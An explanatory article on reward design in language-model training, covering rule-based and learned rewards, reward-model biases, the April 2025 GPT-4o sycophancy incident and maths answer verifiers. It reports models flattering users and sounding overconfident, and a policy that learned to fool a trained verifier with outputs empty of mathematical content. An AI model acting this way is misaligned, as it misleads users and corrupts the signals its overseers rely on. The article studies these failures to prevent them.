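If the helpfulness and safety scores are added, a very helpful but dangerous answer can still get the highest reward when the safety weights are too small. Multiplying the scores prevents this when the safety score is 0, because the reward is then 0 however helpful the answer is. A milder violation can still score higher than a refusal. For example, an answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0.4 gets only 0.4.

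In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with refusal training in two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But Yuan and colleagues changed the fine-tuning examples as well as the reward, and they didn't test Rule Based Rewards, so it's hard to tell how much multiplying the scores contributed.

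### AutoRule: extracting the rules from preferences

OpenAI started with a policy and wrote its propositions by hand. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) instead have a language model derive the rules from preference data. They gave 256 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences generated by language models, to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain why one response in each pair was preferred. The model then extracted rules from its own written reasoning and merged the duplicates, which left 25. One rule is to seek clarification when a request is ambiguous, and another is to check answers against the context provided.

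During training, Llama 3 8B Instruct decides whether each response satisfies each rule, and the total reward is

r_total = r_model + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5 − KL penalty.

Each of the 25 rules is therefore worth 0.4. The −7.5 makes no difference to training, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group. Wang and Xiong sampled only two responses per prompt. Standardising two different rewards gives the same two values however far apart they were, so each update depends only on which response scored higher. The factor of 10 thus determines how often the rules reverse the reward model's ranking. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a response that satisfies three more rules than the other gets the higher total unless the reward model scores the other more than 1.2 higher.

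The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's on UltraFeedback prompts. It also shows how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Training | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
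|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the reward model only | 75.9% | 15.1% |
| GRPO with settings tuned to control length | 75.9% | 16.8% |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% |
| AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| AutoRule without the conciseness requirement | 74.6–75.7% | 14.5–16.5% |

Wang and Xiong report the increase from 16.8% to 21.6% as a 28.6% relative improvement. The gain on UltraFeedback is only about one percentage point. For MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, they extracted separate rules from half of the questions and tested on the other half. The second-turn score rose from 7.38 to 7.83 out of 10, while the first-turn score fell slightly.

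The last row of the table suggests that these results may depend on a requirement to be concise. In the main version, Llama 3 was to answer "yes" only if the response satisfied the rule and was also concise, so each of the 25 rules was also a rule about length. The two versions without this requirement did worse than the best baseline on both tests. Only one of them also changed the scaling of the rule reward.

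The extracted rules therefore don't seem to have helped without the demand for brevity. They may have helped in combination with it, since AutoRule did much better than the two baselines that controlled length in other ways. Wang and Xiong don't report a run in which Llama 3 judged only whether the response was concise, which would have shown how much the rules added. Oddly, the two extracted rules about brevity agreed least often with the preferences in UltraFeedback, at about 67%, while the other rules ranged from 70% to 86%.

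Rules taken from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning led to a win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.7% for rules taken from its final explanations. This fits the idea that the reasoning contains more specific points. But both scores are well above those of the versions without the conciseness requirement, so the source of the rules seems to matter less than that requirement.

AutoRule may also make reward hacking less likely. Wang and Xiong trained policies for two passes over the data and tested them during training. On UltraFeedback, the win rates of plain GRPO and GRPO with a length penalty began to fall after step 52, while those of AutoRule and the version with tuned settings held steady. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about five percentage points ahead of all the baselines. Each test used only 128 prompts, so a single five-point difference could easily be noise, but AutoRule was consistently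 ahead.

It isn't obvious why rules extracted from preference data should help a reward model trained on the same kind of data. OpenAI's rules contain a safety policy that its helpfulness comparisons don't cover, whereas AutoRule's 25 rules summarise 256 comparisons and its reward model was trained on about 33,000. Part of the benefit may come from the judge, Llama 3 8B Instruct. It was trained separately from the reward model and so probably makes different mistakes, as another member of an ensemble would. But its judgements are fairly noisy. When Wang and Xiong repeated judgements 100 times each with random sampling, the more common answer came up about 84% of the time on average.

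The rules also slowed training. One pass over the data took 15 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4 hours for GRPO with the reward model alone.

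## Biases learned from preference data: an open 2026 recipe and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A preference label records which response won but not why. If longer or more flattering answers tend to win, a reward model trained on the labels will score length and flattery highly, even though nobody wrote a rule favouring them. Outsiders can rarely trace such a bias from the data to the policy, because most developers keep their preference data and reward models private. They can trace it most of the way in Rufus-Air, a training recipe that Amazon researchers published in September 2026, because it uses public prompts and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

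### Building Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. Language models had labelled many of the pairs, and the quality varied. Training on 12 million extra pairs without checking them did not improve their initial reward model.

They therefore began with a smaller set that people could help check. For each pair, a language model wrote a description of the task, the qualities a user would want and a guideline for choosing between the two responses. Annotators then decided which response was better. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also ask language models for help, but they made the final choice.

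In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, tested it on the human-labelled pairs, and searched the unchecked data for similar pairs, retrieving more where the reward model had done worse. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones. If it was right with probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs for a probability of 0.6 and one for 0.95. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. This process produced about a million pairs.

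Models checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair kept it. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. Another filter used a reward model trained only on the human-checked labels. After filtering, 26 million pairs were left. Such filters catch labels that conflict with the models' predictions, but they can't catch a bias that the models share with the original labels.

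Human checking seems to have mattered most when annotators had good tools. Liu and colleagues measured a reward model's average benchmark score after different kinds of checking.

| Human checking | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Annotators also saw the written description and guideline | 72.1 |
| Annotators also followed the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

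Each row used a different subset of the data. The choice of subset alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be noise. In a related test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

The final training used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and produced eight scalar reward models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

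*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four responses and has to give the only good one the highest score, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones.

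| Domain | What the reward model has to recognise | Prompts | Skywork, Llama-based 8B | Skywork, Qwen-based 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The response without factual errors | 475 | 84.6 | 79.9 |
| Precise instruction following | The response that obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter u | 160 | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| Math | The correct solution | 183 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| Safety | The response that rightly complies or refuses | 450 | 96.7 | 94.0 |
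| Focus | The response that stays on topic | 495 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Ties | All the right answers, without strong favourites | 102 | 81.2 | 72.9 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 78.4 |

The Llama-based model had the highest average of the models Malik and colleagues listed. A version trained on the 26 million pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed scored even higher, at 86.5, so many of the discarded labels were probably wrong.

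The scores for precise instruction following show how a learned reward compares with a rule. Programs checked whether each response obeyed its constraint, so the same programs would score 100% on this domain. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based reward model got half of the prompts wrong.

A reward model's benchmark score is better evidence of how well it will pick the best of several responses than of how well it will train a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on standard tests, and the results correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87. They also used 17 reward models in PPO. Those built on the same starting model as the policy and trained on similar prompts produced about equally good policies, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models built on a different starting model often failed to improve the policy,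 even when they scored highly.

### How Rufus-Air used it

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. Mathematics and coding, where programs check the answers, come early. RLHF comes last, to minimize the time the policy spends training against a reward it can exploit. The earlier stages had made the model's answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and none of them included a check for harmful or incoherent content.

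The reward came from the Qwen-based Skywork model in the table, whereas Rufus-Air is a GLM model. Malik and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch.

RLHF needed only prompts, not labels. Chang and colleagues considered three preference datasets as sources and scored the responses already in them.

| Source of prompts | Usable pairs | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average tokens, chosen | Average tokens, rejected |
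|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 | 73 |

When Chang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The dataset looks like the best match for the reward model because its chosen and rejected responses are furthest apart, but they concluded that the model couldn't reliably score answers to such varied and complex instructions. Prompts about following instructions or using tools failed for a similar reason, which fits the 50% in the benchmark table.

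Training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, also damaged coding and instruction following at first. Chang and colleagues then removed examples with empty or otherwise degenerate responses and trained on the remaining 75,815 prompts. They give no scores for these trials, so it is hard to tell how close the choice was. They also don't explain why they ruled out the Arena prompts.

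A linear length penalty, a programmatic rule that corrects a learned reward, then adjusted the reward model's score. It lowered the score of an overlong response only if that score was positive, perhaps because shrinking a negative score towards zero would have raised it.

The cut-off at zero is awkward because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. If every response to a prompt scores below zero, the penalty has no effect, however long the responses are. The recorded HH-RLHF responses averaged well below zero, although Rufus-Air's own answers may score much higher.

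Every five steps, Chang and colleagues checked the average reward on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended requests that were not in the training data. This check can detect a policy that has improved only on its training prompts, but it can't detect reward hacking, because the same Skywork model scored the responses in both training and the check.

The final test used Arena-Hard v2 too, but with Claude Sonnet 4 comparing the answers with those of an early GPT-4.

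| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts (win rate) | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (win rate) | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| IFBench, instruction following | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| BrowseComp, web search | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| Seal-0, web search with conflicting results | 54.0% | 51.4% |

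A different model preferred the new answers, so the policy did more than learn the quirks of one reward model. The large gain in creative writing started from a low base, though, and the official chat version of GLM-4.5-Air still did better, at 60.3%. The policy mostly kept its other abilities. The benchmarks don't measure overconfidence, flattery or harmlessness, although harmlessness was one of the aims of the stage.

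### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Some biases come from the people who label the preference data. Lambert mentions prefix bias, where the opening of a response influences the annotator's choice too much, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. Instructions to annotators rarely cover sycophancy, and it is harder to detect than excessive length or heavy formatting.

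A reward model can learn a bias even from good labels. Detailed answers are often better and confident answers are often correct, so a reward model that relies on detail and confidence will predict many labels correctly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it is also easier for a policy to produce such features than to improve its reasoning.

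Optimisation can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. Suppose also that the reference model writes each answer half the time. The optimal policy under a KL penalty writes the longer one with odds of

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

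At β = 1 this gives 60%, the same as the labellers. At β = 0.1 it gives 98%, so the policy is far more one-sided than the labellers even though the reward model reproduces their preference exactly.

### Which biases remain in current reward models

Better data has reduced the influence of style. Liu and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies how elaborately the better and worse responses are written. The Qwen-based 8B model picked the better response 91.9% of the time when style favoured it and 70.1% when style favoured the worse one. For an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 88.9% and 42.1%.

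*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for other biases. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the one used for Rufus-Air. The others were a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred the wrong answer to the padded correct one, probably because their developers had worked to remove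 the preference for length.

The direction of a length bias can depend on the responses being scored. The Llama-based Skywork model was one of the models that penalised padding in mathematics, but its scores rose with length on the varied responses in RewardBench 2 (correlation 0.27).

Expressions of doubt lowered the score in all five reward models. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Wrong answers also scored higher when stated directly than when stated with doubt. Training a policy against these models therefore rewards it for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

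To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model judged correctly on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen-based 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama-based 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen-based 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
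| Allen Institute, Llama-based 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. Rufus-Air's reward model was the least sycophantic of the five, but a user's contrary suggestion still overturned its correct judgement in almost a quarter of cases.

The reward models also scored text higher or lower when it resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation between resemblance and score averaged only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

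### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the finished reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes the score from them. The researchers averaged h over responses with a feature, such as doubt, and over matching responses without it. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length one, is a direction p. They then replaced h with

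h − α(p · h)p,

where α = 1 removes everything along that direction. If the last layer computes a weighted sum w · h, the score changes by −α(p · h)(w · p), which is the part of the reward that depended on the feature's direction.

This worked fairly well for length, doubt and the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when all three corrections were applied. When the length-corrected reward models chose among 64 solutions to math problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

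The strength of the correction has to be chosen carefully. Fein and colleagues appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the level each reward model preferred and whether that model was right about the question. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model, presumably because some of what the correction removed was useful.

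Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce sycophantic agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones. Agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour, so a reward model that ignored agreement would also be worse.

### When one bias replaces another

A length penalty is easy to compute, but length is rarely the only thing it changes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against the Llama-based 8B Skywork model, using the reward

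r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They did four training runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
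| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. At λ = 8, ten tokens expressing doubt lower the reward by 0.8 points, and the reward model already gives expressions of doubt lower scores, so leaving them out raises the reward in two ways. The runs without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear that the two changes are one effect, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and shorter answers may have reduced accuracy in another way, for instance by leaving less room to recall relevant facts.

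They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't, in general, reveal whether the correction will help. In their example, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. The starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution. The correction then changes the optimised policy's averages by

confidence: −cov(length, confidence)/β

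quality: −cov(length, quality)/β,

where cov is the covariance in the starting policy's responses. Take β = 1 and suppose that this policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, and better, with a covariance of 0.5. Removing length from the reward raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.5. With a starting policy whose longer answers tend to be worse, the same correction would raise quality. The test set is the same in both cases, so its results are too, even if the testers know the true quality of every response.

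The proof assumes that the test responses differ from the starting policy's own. If they come from that policy, a developer can estimate the effect by reweighting them, although the estimate becomes unreliable once optimisation favours responses that the policy rarely writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses that the corrected reward selects or trains a policy to write, using at least two starting policies.

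They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none had reported enough to rule out substitution. They also retested a method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. However, a policy's answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before.

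A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had blamed the poster in every case. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

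Rufus-Air combined a Skywork reward model, GRPO and a length penalty, so the same substitution could have happened there. The benchmarks Chang and colleagues monitored would probably not have shown it, since mathematics and instruction-following scores don't necessarily fall when a model becomes overconfident.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

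OpenAI trains its chat models against several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April 2025 GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal can weaken the influence of an existing one without altering it. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but when the two signals are added, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.2.

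| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the weight passes about 36%. Below that, the honest answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks as the weight rises, and other small changes that favour agreement could then reverse the order. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual weights or explained how it turned ratings into a reward for responses that no user had seen, which presumably required a model to predict the ratings.

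OpenAI's account of the cause is an inference. The company knows that it added the user-rating signal and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but it links the two with words like "believe" and "likely" and calls its explanation an early assessment. It could have tested the explanation by training the same update without the user ratings and comparing the two models, but it describes no such experiment. It is even more cautious about memory, because it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

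OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation before release measured it.

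The trial with users was a weak check on this change because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had just begun to reward high ratings. If people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, that tendency would bias both the training and the trial. Rufus-Air's test on new prompts had a similar weakness, since the reward model used in training also scored the results.

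OpenAI weighed good metrics against its testers' unease and chose to launch the update. The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

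In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would change what the reward measures, but long-term satisfaction is harder to observe than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the fuller account, OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good.

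## Checking mathematical answers: hand-written rules against trained verifiers

In mathematics, developers can grade responses against an answer key instead of relying on what users like, but they still need a way to decide whether a response matches the key. Many projects use a program for this, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1. Others use a language model, which recognises more of the correct answers but may also accept nonsense that a program would reject.

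### How rule checkers lose correct answers

A rule checker finds the final answer in a response, usually in a box specified in the prompt, strips away formatting and compares the rest with the reference answer. The simplest checkers mostly compare strings. Better ones parse both answers as mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal. Even these accept equivalent answers in different units, such as 0.5π in radians and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes, only if somebody has written a rule for them.

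*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on four collections of maths problems. The reference labels for which responses were correct came from GPT-4o and closely matched those of two human annotators. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher for every checker. Recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, was lower. The table gives recall on responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

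| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Huang and colleagues give the average recall of rule checkers (the share of correct answers they accept) as 86%, but that figure matches only the simplest of the three checkers. The other two have a recall of 92% or 93%. On a collection of science questions, however, recall was between 35% and 58%.

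Recall also fell as the model writing the answers got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers tend to be harder to compare. One problem is to find the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The answer key has a binomial coefficient, and the checker rejected the model's equivalent answer, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

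Many other failures come from how an answer is written, not from difficult mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection is a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. Two of the four were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are a poor estimate of the error rate in training. But they show that a checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker.

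Xin also found that one checker accepts wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when the correct number was smaller. A policy can't gain much from this, because it has to come very close to the right answer first.

### Why wrong rejections matter more for a better policy

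Suppose a policy answers a share p of its questions correctly, and a checker has recall r and never accepts a wrong answer. The share of its rejections that are mistakes is then

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

If a checker rejects every wrong answer and accepts 90% of correct ones (a recall of 90%), 9% of the answers it rejects are correct when the policy is right half the time, and 47% when the policy is right nine times out of ten. The checker's rejections therefore become less reliable as the policy improves, even if its recall stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct.

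GRPO can turn a checker's mistake into a strong training signal. If a policy writes eight correct responses to a question and the checker rejects one because of its notation, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. If the checker had accepted all eight, every advantage would be zero.

When a checker rejects correct answers because of their form, the effect is harmless if the policy only learns to write answers in a form the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put a box around the answer and, in one case, to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English. The effect is more harmful when the policy can't find an accepted form, because training then discourages correct solutions to that kind of problem.

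### Giving rejected answers a second look

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a hybrid verifier. The rule checker goes first, and a language model looks only at the answers that it rejected. An answer counts as correct if either of them accepts it. If m is the model's recall on the correct answers that the rules missed, then

hybrid recall = r + (1 − r) · m.

On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify had a recall of 93.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier, recognised half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Recovering half of the missing 6.5% gives a combined recall of about 96.8%, which matches what Huang and colleagues measured. Precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. The combination still depended mostly on the rules. Used alone, the small model had a recall of only 77%, partly because it overthought easy cases.

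They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. Its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rule checker and to 57.3 with the hybrid. Training took about a quarter longer with the hybrid, but the model trained with the rule checker did not catch up when it was trained for longer. The scores are from each run's best checkpoint, and there seems to have been only one run per verifier, so the 2.3-point gap is uncertain.

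Other teams found gains of a similar size or smaller. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, consulting the small verifier TinyV after the rules rejected an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points. Replacing Math-Verify with xVerify added only 0.8 points, although xVerify is far more accurate on fixed test sets. A much more accurate verifier may therefore improve the policy only slightly.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy learned to fool

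Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the 1.5B model by fine-tuning it. They had the 32B reasoning model write eight responses to each of 1,000 maths problems, and GPT-4o marked each response as correct or incorrect. The 1.5B model then wrote its own judgements of the responses, and the researchers trained it on the about 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o.

The training improved the verifier by the usual measures. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the verifier's average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. The researchers named the trained model R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and used it in the hybrid verifier in place of the untrained one.

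Training looked normal for about 450 iterations, and then the reward rose sharply. Huang and colleagues had been checking each saved version of the policy by having GPT-4o score its answers to 1,000 training questions, and by that measure the policy was getting worse. It had learned to produce outputs that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The true reward fell steeply towards the end of the run, and the benchmark scores collapsed.

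The same thing happened on two other collections of problems, after about 400 and 200 iterations. The table compares this verifier, used as part of a hybrid, with general-verifier, a 1.5B model that another team had fine-tuned for the same job and that was also used in a hybrid. The first two rows are averages over the six maths benchmarks, and the last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

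| Training problems | Before training | Rules only | With general-verifier | With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

These results again come from the best checkpoints, so they don't include the collapse. Even so, the policy trained with the hacked verifier never did better on the science questions than the model it started from.

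The rule checker in the hybrid didn't protect the policy from a model that accepted meaningless outputs. The checker correctly rejected these outputs, but the hybrid sends rejected answers to the model, whose acceptance is final. The hybrid only prevents the model from wrongly rejecting answers that the rules recognise as correct.

The failure had not shown up in testing because the test set contained only genuine attempts at the problems, just as the feeding robot's test data had almost no recordings of a spoon behind the head.

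### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi explain why some inaccurate verifiers work well and some fairly accurate ones fail. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, purely at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

1 − a − b.

As long as this difference is positive, correct answers still earn more reward on average, and the policy mostly just learns more slowly. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey cites, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced the difference to 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, so tolerance for these errors depends on the policy.

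The formula may also help explain why better recall brings only modest gains. Raising recall from 93.5% to 96.8% increases the difference by about 0.03 if nothing else changes, and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group anyway. The remaining benefit comes mainly from no longer penalising particular kinds of correct answer.

An error that a policy can trigger at will has a very different effect. Egashira and colleagues, also cited in the survey, deliberately made a checker for arithmetic tasks accept any response containing a particular word. The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. That makes sense for a policy that can solve most of the tasks, since trying to solve them earns more reward than a trick that works half the time. On problems the policy can hardly ever solve,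 the same trick would earn more reward.

As with reward models, a verifier with high average accuracy can still have such a flaw, but accurate verifiers aren't generally easier to exploit. Of the verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested on rejected answers, general-verifier had the highest recall, at 86%, and it showed no sign of reward hacking in any of their runs.

### Does reasoning make a verifier easier to fool?

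Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of fake answer, such as meaningless text and bare assertions of correctness. Some of the verifiers were generative, which here means they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The two xVerify models were discriminative and gave the verdict straight away. The table shows how often the fakes succeeded, averaged over all 13 kinds, and what happened when the verifier was part of the reward.

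| Verifier | Reasons first? | Fine-tuned as a verifier? | Fakes accepted | Reward hacking in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | No | 12.3% | Not seen |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | Yes | 18.8% | In all three runs |
| general-verifier | Yes | Yes | 7.7% | Not seen |
| xVerify-3B | No | Yes | 0.4% | Not seen |
| xVerify-0.5B | No | Yes | 0.1% | Not tested |

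There are two proposed explanations for xVerify's resistance to misleading answers. The first is that such answers can distort a verifier's written reasoning, and xVerify doesn't write any. The second is that training on plain right-or-wrong labels teaches a model to ignore superficial features of the text.

The training run with xVerify-3B fits this account. The verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every reported checkpoint up to step 550, and the policy reached 21.7% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, slightly above the other policies trained on DeepScaleR. The smallest verifier in the table was the hardest to fool, so size doesn't explain the result either.

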